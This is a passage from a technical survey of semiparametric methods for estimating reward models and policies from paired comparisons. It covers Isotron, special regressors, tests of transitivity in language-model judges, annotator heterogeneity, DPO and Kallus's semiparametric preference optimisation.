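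The loss can be large, as the earlier readability example shows when we vary the value of a fact. With one extra fact in every pair, readability differences from −5 to 5, and 10,000 comparisons, the standard errors for that value are as follows.

| True value of a fact | Indices with both kinds of pair | Logistic regression | Bound with unknown link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 to 3 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
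| 4 | −1 to 1 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| 4.8 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.062 | 0.100 |

The second column gives the range of index values at which y₁ has the extra fact in some pairs and y₀ has it in others. Comparisons outside this range help to estimate the link but add no information about the value of a fact. When a fact is worth 2 points, not knowing the link barely increases the number of comparisons needed for the same precision. At 4.8 points, about 2.6 times as many are needed. If a fact were worth more than five points, the two groups of pairs would have no index values in common, and its value could not be identified without assuming a logistic link.

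A kernel estimate of the link converges more slowly than n^(−1/2), but it doesn't slow down the weights, because near the true θ a small error in the estimated link has no first-order effect on the equation for the weights. The remaining effect depends on the square of the error. If the link is off by n^(−2/5), the square is n^(−4/5), well below the sampling noise of n^(−1/2). Kallus uses the same property for policies.

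In Spady and Klein's simulations, the efficiency losses relative to maximum likelihood with the correct link could be modest. The estimator's objective is not convex and depends on a bandwidth. *Indirect Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models* (2014) reports that users have found the estimator difficult to implement and proposes a simulation-based alternative.

### Average derivatives

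One can also recover the weights without searching over them. Let p(d) be the win rate at feature difference d. In a single-index model p(d) = F(θ·d), and by the chain rule

∇p(d) = F′(θ·d) θ.

The gradient of the win rate lists its slope in each feature, and at every d it is a multiple of θ. If a fact is worth twice as much as an example, the win rate rises twice as fast with facts as with examples, whether the comparison is close or lopsided. Any weighted average of the gradients is therefore also proportional to θ, provided the average slope of the link is not zero.

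Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients*, weight the gradient by the density f of the feature differences. The reason for this choice appears when we integrate by parts:

E[f(d) ∇p(d)] = ∫ f² ∇p = −2 ∫ p f ∇f = −2 E[z ∇f(d)].

The boundary terms vanish under the assumption that f falls to zero at the edge of its range. The last expression no longer contains the unknown win rate, so the analyst only has to estimate the density of the features, take its gradient at each comparison, multiply by the label and average. This gives an explicit formula, which amounts to combining the slopes (zᵢ − zⱼ)/(dᵢ − dⱼ) between pairs of comparisons, with little weight on pairs that are far apart.

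The estimator converges at the rate n^(−1/2). Each estimated density gradient converges more slowly, but averaging them removes much of the error. However, every feature must be continuous. Whether a response cites a source is a yes-or-no feature, so the win rate has no slope with respect to it. No feature may be a function of the others either, so length and length squared cannot both be features.

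Another problem is that fewer comparisons fall within the kernel's window as the number of features grows. Suppose the features are independent and evenly spread, and the kernel covers a fifth of the range of each. With two features and a million comparisons, a typical window contains about 40,000 comparisons. With ten features, the expected number is 0.1. A wider window introduces bias, which Powell and colleagues remove by using kernels that give some comparisons negative weight. The density must have more derivatives as the number of features grows: four for two features, eight for ten, and 4,099 for the 8,192 entries of a large model's representation.

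They tested the method on samples of 50 observations with two features of equal weight. When the noise was normal, probit maximum likelihood had the correct link, and its root-mean-square error was 0.38 for each weight. A rescaled version of the average-derivative estimator had errors of 0.44 and 0.52. When the noise grew with the index, probit overestimated one weight by 17% on average and underestimated the other by 19%, while the rescaled average-derivative estimator was off by 6% and 10%. But its root-mean-square errors were only slightly lower than probit's, and the kernels with negative weights did not systematically reduce bias.

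### The Isotron algorithms

Average derivatives need no search, but methods that fit the link and the weights together usually have a non-convex objective, and a search may never find its best point. In 2009 Kalai and Sastry introduced Isotron, which provably reaches good predictions in a reasonable time. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and repeats two steps:

1. Fit an increasing link u to the current indices by pooling adjacent violators.
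2. Replace θ by θ + (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − u(θ·dᵢ)) dᵢ.

The second step increases the weight on a feature if responses with more of it win more often than the current fit predicts. The score estimator of Balabdaoui and colleagues sets the sum in this step to zero, except for its component along θ. *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (2024) describes each round as choosing the best link for the current weights and then taking a gradient step.

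The original guarantee requires a fresh sample of comparisons in every round, which wastes labels. Kakade, Kanade and colleagues (2011) remove this requirement in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression* by limiting how steep the fitted link can be. Their version, L-Isotron, assumes that the true link also has a bounded slope and that the features and true weights have bounded length.

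Their proof tracks the squared distance between the current weights and the true ones. A round whose predictions have squared error ε reduces this distance by about ε, apart from sampling error. If the distance starts at W², the predictions can't stay worse than ε for more than about W²/ε rounds. Some round must therefore predict well, and the developer can find it by checking each round on held-out comparisons.

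For a fixed number of features, the squared error of the predicted win rates is at most of order n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms. A second bound, of order n^(−1/4), doesn't depend on the number of features. If we ignore constants, the bounds for a million comparisons are about 0.01 and 0.03, which correspond to typical errors of 10 and 18 percentage points in the win rate. These are worst-case bounds, so actual errors may be much smaller.

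L-Isotron's guarantee covers predicted win rates, not the reward's weights. If longer responses in the data nearly always contain more facts, a reward based on length and one based on facts predict nearly the same win rates there, so L-Isotron may return either. A policy trained on the length-based reward could then produce long responses with no additional facts.

### Special regressors

All the estimators so far give responses a reward computed from features. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, instead give each item its own free score, as one would when ranking language models or sports teams. Item i beats item j in a given comparison with probability

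F(θᵢ − θⱼ + X·γ),

where θᵢ and θⱼ are now the merits of the items, X is a list of covariates for this comparison, such as which team plays at home, and F is an unknown symmetric link.

Their method relies on a special regressor, an idea from Lewbel. This is a continuous covariate x with a coefficient of known sign, which we can set to 1. Let c be everything else that affects the outcome: the merit gap, plus the effects of the other covariates, minus the noise. Item i wins, so that z = 1, when x + c > 0. Now define

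Y = (z − 1{x > 0}) / f(x),

where f is the density of x given the other covariates. Y is zero when the item favoured by x wins. Averaging over x cancels the density:

E[Y | c] = ∫ (1{x + c > 0} − 1{x > 0}) dx = c.

If c is positive, the integrand is 1 between −c and 0 and zero elsewhere, so the integral is c. If c is negative, the integrand is −1 over a stretch of length |c|, so the integral is again c. When the noise has mean zero, averaging over it leaves the merit gap plus the covariate effects. The transformed binary outcome is therefore a noisy measurement of the reward difference, which ordinary least squares can estimate.

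For example, suppose x is evenly spread from −5 to 5, so f = 0.1, and the merit gap is 2 with no noise. Item i wins despite a negative x when x lies between −2 and 0. This happens in 20% of comparisons, and Y is then 10. The average of Y is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which equals the merit gap.

Manski showed that a mean-zero assumption identifies nothing by itself. Here it works because x is independent of the noise and varies across the noise's whole range. Song and colleagues note that x only needs to be independent of the noise given the other covariates. Unlike the common-link assumption, this condition lets the amount of noise vary with those covariates, for instance with the topic of a prompt.

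### What a gap in the covariate destroys

Whether the merit gap can be identified depends on the range of x. In a toy example from Song and colleagues, the noise is evenly spread between −1 and 1, the merit gap is 1, and x lies either between −5 and −2 or between 2 and 5. When x is above 2, x plus the gap exceeds 3, so item i always wins. When x is below −2, the sum is below −1, so item i always loses. A merit gap of 0.5 would produce the same outcomes, so the gap is not identified.

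A gap of −0.5 also fits, because x still outweighs the gap and the noise together. The data therefore don't identify even the order of the two items. If x could take any value between −5 and 5, some comparisons would have x near −1, where the outcome is uncertain, and those comparisons would identify the gap.

Song and colleagues therefore require x to have a positive density over an interval wide enough to offset every possible value of c. If the interval is too narrow, the integral truncates c at the interval's ends, and large gaps look smaller than they are. Song and colleagues also require the other covariates to vary in ways that the merits cannot explain. For example, the difference between two models' release dates is the same every time the two are compared, so its effect could not be separated from the merits.

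Their asymptotic results assume that the number of items m grows while each pair is compared a fixed number of times. The error in a merit shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/2), and the error in a covariate's coefficient in proportion to 1/m. Both match the usual rate of one over the square root of the number of comparisons, which is proportional to m for each item and to m² for the whole dataset. The density estimate makes the computing time grow in proportion to m⁴.

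In simulations with about 100 items and one comparison per pair, the new estimator had little bias when the noise was normal, while a Bradley–Terry fit was off by 0.17 for one of the merits. This comparison unfairly favors the new estimator, because the Bradley–Terry fit fixed both the coefficient of x and the size of the noise. That fit had a bias of 0.21 even with logistic noise when the noise was not the size it assumed. Ordinary logistic regression would have avoided this bias by estimating the coefficient. With standard logistic noise, for which the Bradley–Terry model was correct, the new estimator had the larger bias in most cases. Part of that bias may arise because the noise is wider in this case, so x covers less of its range.

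### An application to basketball

Song and colleagues apply the method to the 1,230 games of the 2018–19 NBA regular season. Their special regressor is the difference between the two teams' win rates in the previous month, with forecasts used for the first month. The other covariates are home advantage and whether the away team is playing on consecutive days.

Playing at home has an estimated effect of 0.065 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.122), equivalent to 6.5 percentage points of recent wins, the special regressor. The effect of consecutive games is −0.098 and not statistically significant. The Milwaukee Bucks have the highest merit, at 1.98, and the New York Knicks have the lowest, which is set to zero. The ranking mostly follows total wins, but Orlando ranks 21st with 42 wins, while Detroit ranks 14th with 41.

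These data do not meet the method's conditions. A difference between two shares of wins lies between −1 and 1, so the special regressor cannot offset a merit gap of 1.98, even before noise is added. Its distribution also depends on which teams are playing, but the estimated density treats all pairs alike. For example, the Bucks nearly always have the better recent record against the Knicks. The win rate also falls from 86% in the lowest of five intervals of the special regressor to 13% in the highest, which, read literally, means that teams in better form usually lose. A reversed sign in the data would explain this, and the coefficient of −1 that Song and colleagues use would correct for it.

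A developer collecting comparisons of text could create a special regressor by offering annotators a randomly chosen payment for selecting one of the two responses. The developer would know the payment's distribution exactly, and the payment would be independent of the noise. But the payments would have to be large enough to outweigh the largest difference in quality, and annotators would have to trade money against quality in a stable way.

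### Rates and conditions compared

With n = 1,000,000 comparisons, and ignoring constants, the factor n^(−1/3) is 0.01, n^(−2/5) is 0.004 and n^(−1/2) is 0.001. Halving the error takes 8 times as many comparisons at the first rate, 5.7 times at the second and 4 times at the third. The constants can matter as much as the rates. As the readability example showed, two estimators with the same rate can need very different amounts of data when the features barely overlap.

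The table covers linear rewards, but the special-regressor method also allows a free merit for each item. For those merits, n is the number of comparisons per item.

| Estimator | Assumption on noise | What is identified | Feature conditions | Proved rate | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic fit, correct link | Logistic | Order, proportions and scale | Differences not confined to a subspace | n^(−1/2) | None |
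| Logistic fit, wrong link | Common link | Proportions | Linear conditional mean | n^(−1/2) | None |
| Maximum score | Median restriction | Proportions | A continuous feature that varies across the point where annotators are evenly divided | n^(−1/3) | None |
| Smoothed maximum score | Median restriction, smooth win rates | Proportions | As for maximum score | n^(−2/5) with two derivatives | Bandwidth |
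| Maximum rank correlation | Common link | Proportions | A continuous feature, with overlap anywhere on the index | n^(−1/2) | None |
| Cosslett's likelihood | Common link | Proportions | A continuous feature with enough variation | n^(−1/3); n^(−1/2) open | None |
| Score equation with monotone link | Common link | Proportions | All features continuous | n^(−1/2) | None in the simple version |
| Ichimura's least squares | Win rate depends on one index, in any way | Proportions, apart from sign | A continuous feature | n^(−1/2) | Bandwidth |
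| Klein–Spady | Win rate depends on one index, in any way | Proportions, apart from sign | A continuous feature | n^(−1/2), lowest variance | Bandwidth |
| Average derivatives | One index, average slope not zero | Proportions, with the sign if the link increases | All features continuous, smooth density | n^(−1/2) | Bandwidth and kernel |
| L-Isotron | Common link with bounded slope | Win rates | Bounded features | n^(−1/6) for win rates | Number of rounds |
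| Special regressor | Mean zero, independent of one covariate given the others | Proportions | That covariate continuous, of known sign and very wide range | n^(−1/2) | Bandwidth |

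## Whether the identification conditions hold for language-model reward data

Most of the estimators above need a feature that varies continuously, and many also need a common link. Text has no strictly continuous features, and tests suggest that language models' judgements do not share a link. Some of these failures hardly matter in practice, but others change what we can learn from the comparisons.

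### Continuous features when the data are text

A language model can produce only finitely many responses of a given length, so an embedding (the list of numbers a network uses to represent a text) takes only finitely many values. With such features, the median restriction generally identifies only a range of weights, but the range may be narrow enough to ignore. In the readability example, scores in steps of 0.1 would determine the value of a fact to within 0.1 points. The maximum score estimator had a typical error of about 0.25 points with 10,000 comparisons, so sampling error would matter more than the steps.

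Embeddings are also bounded. A linear head, which is a weighted sum fitted to a fixed embedding, can still be identified, but only if the data contain many kinds of comparisons between closely matched responses. If the more accurate response always wins, for example, the median restriction gives only a lower bound on the value of accuracy.

The number of embedding entries is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3, and note that comparisons identify the weights only in directions that change some reward difference. With 3,000 comparisons, at least 1,096 of the 4,096 directions change none, whatever the link. More comparisons can fix this, but they can't make the entries vary freely. All 4,096 are functions of the same text, and they may lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. Average-derivative methods need a joint density over all the features,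 which features confined to such a surface don't have. Even the standard theorems for maximum score and rank correlation need one entry that keeps varying when the others stay fixed. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the weights may still be identified without them. Compressing the embedding to a short list of features would help, but whatever the compression leaves out becomes part of the noise.

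When all of a network's weights are trained, it has no fixed list of features. Two networks can have different representations and identical rewards, so the data could identify only the reward function itself. The relevant condition is Kallus's richness condition, which concerns the differences in reward between responses under every reward function the network could express. This condition is hard to check from a dataset.

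The available theory for networks assumes away much of this difficulty. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* takes the embedding as known and the link as logistic, and bounds the error in predicted win rates, measured by a truncated KL divergence. Apart from logarithms, the bound shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1+α)s/((1+α)s+d)),

where d is the number of embedding entries, s measures the smoothness of the true win rates and α is a further regularity constant. With s = 2, α = 1 and d = 4,096, the exponent is about −0.001, and halving the bound would take more than 10³⁰⁰ times as many comparisons. Reward models plainly learn faster than that, presumably because rewards depend on far fewer than 4,096 directions, but the theorem doesn't describe the structure they exploit.

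A developer who relaxes the link only in the last layer should check how the representation was trained. If it was trained on the same labels with a logistic loss, it has already adapted to the logistic link, and standard errors that treat it as fixed will be too small.

### One pair per prompt

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts reward data with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 times per model. In a typical reward dataset, each response appears in a single comparison, so N responses have only N/2 labels. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, even when the link is known.

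With one pair per prompt, there are no chains of responses, so any information about proportions has to come from structure that the prompts share.

Suppose the reward is linear, and one prompt has a pair of responses that differ by a fact, another a pair that differ by an example, and a third a pair that differ by both. The third reward gap is then the sum of the other two, so these comparisons constrain the link in the same way as a loop among three responses to one prompt. But this requires a fact and an example to each be worth the same on every prompt. Suppose the link is logistic and each is worth 1 unit on the first two prompts but 2 units on the third, which is more technical, so the third gap is 4 units. The win rates are 73%, 73% and 98%. An analyst who assumes constant values would infer a link that gives 73% at one unit and 98% at two, where the logistic link gives 88%. The analyst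 would then attribute a difference in values between prompts to the annotators' noise, and these comparisons fit both explanations equally well.

The same paper proposes asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. It proves that if the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of a common shape, and accuracy rises with the reward gap at a decreasing rate, such comparisons produce correct labels at least as often on average as comparisons within a prompt. They would also connect the prompts directly and fix the constant that is otherwise free for each prompt. I expect a drawback, though, because it is odd to ask whether a poem is better as a poem than a program is as a program, and the noise in the answers may differ from the noise in ordinary comparisons.

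### Noise that varies with the prompt, the response and the annotator

A common link requires a given reward gap to produce the same choice probability for every prompt and pair of responses. But annotators may miss a gap between two long responses that they would notice between two short ones, and they may miss gaps on prompts outside their expertise. If the developer records length or topic, the analyst can fit a separate link for each length or topic group, but nobody directly records how difficult each comparison is.

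Pairs can share a common link even when annotators differ in reliability. In a model that Liu and colleagues describe, annotator j prefers y₁ with probability σ(βⱼΔ), where Δ is the reward difference and βⱼ measures reliability. If the developer assigns annotators at random, the pooled win rate is the average of σ(βⱼΔ) over annotators. This average depends only on Δ and increases with it, so all pairs still share one link, although it is no longer logistic. Suppose half the annotators have β = 0.5 and half have β = 4. A gap of 1 then gives a pooled win rate of 80%, and a gap of 4 gives 94%. A logistic fit to each pair separately would make the second gap look about twice as large as the first, when it is four times as large.

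Random assignment of annotators to prompts is essential for a common link. If reliable annotators (β = 2) label the programming prompts and unreliable ones (β = 0.5) label the medical prompts, a reward gap of 1 leads annotators to choose the better response 88% of the time on programming prompts and 62% on medical ones. Liu and colleagues also point out that an annotator's reliability may vary with the kind of prompt, and random assignment doesn't restore a common link across prompts in that case. The median restriction still holds in all these cases because every annotator has the same reward.

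### Annotators who want different things

Suppose that annotators disagree about the reward itself. Half want brief answers and half want detailed ones. Response B is brief and response D is detailed. The first group's reward is 6 units higher for B than for D, and the second group's is 6 units higher for D than for B. A third response, E, is a copy of B with a factual error that lowers its reward by 2 units for both groups. Within each group, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

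| Comparison | Group that wants brevity | Group that wants detail | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over D | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| B over E | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| D over E | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

B and D tie in the pooled data, so any single reward with a strictly increasing common link must give them the same value. They should then beat E equally often, but B beats E 88% of the time and D does so 51% of the time. The pooled probability is ½σ(Δ₁) + ½σ(Δ₂), where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two groups' reward differences, and no single reward difference can replace both.

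With more groups, the pooled comparisons may not give a consistent ranking at all. If three groups of equal size rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and their choices are nearly free of noise, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about two-thirds of the time.

### What pooled comparisons estimate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They show that the earlier Borda result still holds with hidden context, so a logistic fit to balanced comparisons ranks responses by their average win rate. Under a mild condition on the noise, this ranking matches the ranking by average reward if the deviations from each response's average reward are independent and have the same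 distribution for every response, which is again the common-link case.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover even the order of average rewards from unlimited comparisons. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The fitted reward therefore penalises responses that mention the grant, although the information matters a great deal to the low-income minority.

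Halpern and colleagues explain that noisy choices don't solve the problem, because a nonlinear link distorts large gaps. For example, everyone in one population might prefer A to B by 0.35 units, while in another two-thirds prefer A by 2 units and one-third prefer B by 8. With logistic noise, A wins 59% of the time in both, but the average gap is 0.35 in A's favour in the first and 1.33 in B's favour in the second.

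The majority's choice is easier to recover. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, apply maximum score to rankings by choosing the order that agrees with as many individual judgements as possible. They allow every rater to have a different pattern of noise, provided that each favours the same item of any pair more often than not. If each of p raters judges one random pair out of n items, the share of pairs in the wrong order is at most of order

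n log n / (p q²),

where q is the smallest difference between the chances of choosing the better and the worse item. Halving q therefore takes four times as many raters. The assumption excludes the groups that want brevity and detail. With opposed groups of unequal size, the same method would target the pooled majority's order, if there is one, and that order could change with the mix of annotators.

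Linear rewards can also lead to what Halpern and colleagues describe as a failure of unanimity. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulates this with two features and two groups of annotators. One group, with 60% of the annotators, has weights (1, 1), and the other has weights (−1, 0). Three responses have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a near-copy. The copy of the last response differs from it by (−0.01, 0.02), an improvement of 0.01 for both groups.

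The larger group's preferred response wins about 60% of the comparisons between any two of the three main responses. The logistic fit therefore makes the gap between the first two responses about equal to the gap between the last two. The first gap is the weight on feature one, and the second is the sum of both weights, so feature two gets a weight near zero. The copy then scores below the original, although everyone prefers the copy. This error became more frequent as the data grew, and with 2,000 comparisons per pair it occurred in all 30 of Rawat's runs. Maximum score estimation with unlimited data would avoid the error, because the larger group's own weights agree with the majority on every pair.

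Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a real case of hidden context, a public dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to extract harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

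They also trained models that give each response a distribution of rewards, and measured the share of the variation in reward that the response itself explains. With normal distributions the share was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the pooled labels. With a more flexible distribution it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower share for the pooled labels is good evidence that the method detects the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The levels are much less informative because they differ so widely between the two versions for the same labels. Both versions also treat the rewards of two responses as independent draws, so they can't represent an annotator who likes B and therefore also likes its near-copy E.

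### Tests of the common link

The most direct test uses language models' own choices, which matter because developers also use models as annotators. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, 50 city populations and 50 isotopes' half-lives. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, with four prompt wordings and both presentation orders.

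Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that a common link imposes on any three options. Sampling noise produces some shortfall even when a common link holds. To estimate how much, they fitted an increasing curve to the win rates, simulated new data from it 1,000 times and measured the shortfall each time.

The observed shortfall was larger in nearly every case. The excess persisted with the wording and order held fixed, so neither can explain it. In 26 of the 27 reported combinations of model and task, the median excess was between about 1 and 9 percentage points. The exception was Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, at 0.02 points. For jokes, the task most like judging responses, the median excess ranged from 1.1 to 5.8 points.

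The simulated data are approximate because the fitted curve relates win rates to differences in average win rate, whereas a common link relates them to differences in reward, and the two agree only roughly. The smaller excesses are therefore weaker evidence than the larger ones. A shortfall can also leave the ranking intact, as the typo example showed. Some violations, however, form cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. The average shortfall doesn't show how common such cycles are.

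Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several orderings. A mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, with some random answering, usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. When the mixture was fitted to human choices in the moral dilemmas, a component that favored protecting children and pregnant women had 59% of the weight, one that roughly reversed this preference had 26%, and a third had 15%. This looks like the case of opposed groups. However, the mixture assigns components to comparisons rather than to people, and it assumes a logistic link within each component. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same pattern.

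Simple counts of cycles are harder to interpret. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o as a judge, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A noisy judge would produce cycles even under a perfect Bradley–Terry model. With the earlier win rates of 73%, 60% and 80%, which a logistic link fits well, single labels for the three pairs form a cycle with probability

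0.73 · 0.60 · 0.20 + 0.27 · 0.40 · 0.80 ≈ 0.17.

These cycle rates would count against a common link only if the judges gave nearly the same answers when asked again.

Tests like Chawla and colleagues' are hard to find for human judgements of model responses. Agreement rates can't replace them. Two independent labels for a pair with win rate p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 0.8, so an average agreement rate shows how lopsided the pairs are and is compatible with any link. Good calibration isn't enough either. If a reward model predicts that its preferred response will win 80% of the time in a set of pairs, and it does, the true win rates could all be 80%, or half could be 95% and half 65%.

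### Data that would help

Collecting two labels per pair would separate those last possibilities. Independent labels agree 68% of the time if every win rate is 80%, and 72.5% under the mixture. With about 430 pairs, that difference is two standard errors. Agreement above 68% could mean that the noise varies or that the reward model has misjudged some gaps, so it would not prove that the common link fails. Agreement close to 68% would support both the link and the fitted gaps at that level.

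Establishing that the responses have a consistent order takes far more labels. Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that failing to find a cycle isn't evidence that there are none. Toyoda's test instead takes the existence of a violation as the null hypothesis. For three responses, if the better one in each pair wins 55% of the time, the test needs about 420 labels per pair for a roughly even chance of confirming a consistent order at the 5% level. At 60%, it needs about 105. Toyoda leaves a corresponding test of strong stochastic transitivity to future work.

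Several responses per prompt would supply the missing loops. The table shows what 30,000 labels buy if annotators label every pair once.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 18,000 |

Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to three helps the most. Beyond three, the developer has to drop many prompts to add a few more loops. Different annotators should label the pairs. If one annotator ranks all the responses and the developer splits the ranking into pairs, the labels can never form a cycle, and their errors are not independent.

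Intermediate responses can calibrate a large gap by dividing it into smaller steps. Responses written separately and about equally different from one another would be safer than successive small edits of one response, because small edits produce near-duplicates, whose differences are unusually easy to see.

Annotator identifiers help distinguish disagreement between annotators from noise in each annotator's choices. Suppose each annotator in the two populations that preferred A 59% of the time judges the same pair twice, with independent noise. An annotator's two answers would match 52% of the time in the uniform population and 86% of the time in the divided one. Annotators who remember their first answer would distort this comparison, so a different second pair that raises the same issue may work better. Halpern and colleagues report that, for linear rewards and under some structural conditions,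 two comparisons per annotator identify the whole distribution of annotators' preferences. They also mention that information about the intensity of preferences can come from asking annotators to choose the best of three responses and from measuring how long they take to decide.

Graded judgements can identify the ratios between reward gaps even with one pair per prompt. Suppose annotators say "much better" when the perceived gap exceeds a threshold c, and the noise has the same distribution for every pair. A pair with gap Δ then gets "better" or "much better" with probability F(Δ), and "much better" with probability F(Δ − c). If one pair gets "much better" half the time, its gap is exactly c. Suppose this pair gets either "better" or "much better" 80% of the time, so F(c) = 0.8. Another pair that gets "much better" 80% of the time must then have a gap of 2c, because F(Δ − c) = F(c). This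 comparison requires all annotators to use the same threshold on every prompt.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found much less intransitivity when language models scored responses one at a time than when they compared pairs. This is only weak evidence for a single underlying reward, because ranking responses by one score each can't produce a cycle.

Developers with a fixed budget also choose which pairs to label. Liu and colleagues describe designs that favour pairs with large feature differences and win rates away from 0 and 1, because these are the most informative under a logistic link. If the link is unknown, the developer also needs pairs across the full range of reward gaps, including pairs where one response nearly always wins, to learn the link's shape. Labelling a random subset of pairs several times each would allow a check on the link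 that the selected pairs can't provide.

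## Learning a policy without knowing the link

Developers usually want a reward function only to train a policy. They can instead skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a logistic link. Kallus extends the idea to an unknown link, still using a fixed set of comparisons. Other methods collect new comparisons at every update and use only the majority's choice.

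### DPO, the logistic case

DPO starts from the earlier formula that expresses the reward through π*, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) does, gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = σ(β[log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π*(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x))]).

The right-hand side no longer contains the reward. DPO replaces π* with a trainable policy π_θ and fits θ by maximum likelihood. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 1%. If the trained policy gives them 2% and 0.5%, it predicts that the first will win 80% of their comparisons.

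DPO's prediction depends on how the probabilities have changed relative to the reference, not on which response the policy produces more often. If the reference gives the better response a probability of 1% and the worse one 10%, and training moves these to 2% and 8%, DPO predicts the winner correctly, but the policy still produces the worse response four times as often. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, add that both responses can lose probability while their ratio shifts towards the better one. They therefore treat DPO's accuracy on comparisons as a measure of reweighting, not of the quality of what the policy generates.

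Wills and colleagues also measure how far a set of preferences is from any Bradley–Terry model. For three responses, they add the log-odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. This sum is always zero under Bradley–Terry. They call the average of its square over random triples the triangle-curl, and it is zero exactly when some reward with a logistic link reproduces the preferences. They prove that a larger network can remove the part of DPO's excess loss that comes from limited capacity, but not the part that comes from the curl.

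Cyclic preferences produce curl, but so does a common link that isn't logistic. Take three responses with rewards 4, 2 and 0, and annotators who answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the logistic link. The log-odds are 1.68 for each gap of 2 and 2.65 for the gap of 4, so the sum around the three responses is 1.68 + 1.68 − 2.65 = 0.71 instead of zero. With unlimited data, DPO behaves like the logistic reward fits described earlier, and can put responses in the wrong order for the same reasons.

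### The policy as a single-index model

Kallus's target is the policy that maximises average reward within a divergence budget κ. By the formula for that policy given earlier, the true reward satisfies

r*(x,y) = β* h*(x,y) + λ*(x), where h*(x,y) = f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Taking the difference between two responses removes λ*(x). If F is the unknown link, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = F(β*[h*(x,y₁) − h*(x,y₀)]) = Ψ(t*),

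where t* is the difference in h* and Ψ(t) = F(β*t). Because F is unknown anyway, the analyst can absorb β* into it. Every candidate policy π_θ has an index t_θ, computed in the same way from its own probabilities. If the optimal policy is one of the candidates, a condition called realisability, then one of these indices makes the single-index model true. Under KL divergence the index is the difference in log-ratios that DPO uses, and DPO is the special case in which Ψ is logistic.

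Econometricians usually model the index as a weighted sum of features and are interested in the weights. Here the index can be any function the network can express, and learning the policy doesn't require identifying the network's parameters. The index needs to be correct only up to a positive factor, because the budget then determines the policy.

For the earlier responses A, B and C with a uniform reference, one learner returns a policy with probabilities 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, and another returns 0.83, 0.11 and 0.05. The second policy's indices are twice the first's, so when the link is unknown, both policies can fit the comparisons equally well. The second policy diverges from the reference by about 0.55 nats, compared with 0.177 for the first. Halving its indices to meet a budget of 0.177 nats gives the first policy.

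If the optimal policy is not among the candidates, the comparisons still follow a single-index model, but no candidate has the right index. Kallus expects each learner to approach its own best approximation, though his theorems don't cover this case. The approximations can differ between learners, and one that fits the comparisons well may still give a poor policy.

Kallus proposes three learners under the name semiparametric preference optimisation (SPO). They share the index and differ in how they deal with Ψ.

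### PSPO: fitting an increasing link

Profiled SPO (PSPO) applies Cosslett's likelihood to the policy's index. In practice the developer alternates between the link and the policy, much as in Isotron:

1. Compute the index of every comparison under the current policy.
2. Fit an increasing link by pooling adjacent violators.
3. Hold the link fixed and take several gradient steps on the policy.
4. Return to the first step.

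Kallus proves that the exact maximiser converges to the optimal policy under his conditions, but he gives no rate. In practice, gradient descent is difficult because the fitted link is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and rarely gives a direction to move in. Kallus makes three changes that his theorem does not cover: he interpolates between the steps, keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, and, for language models, mixes in 5% of a logistic link.

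### OSPO: plugging in a regression

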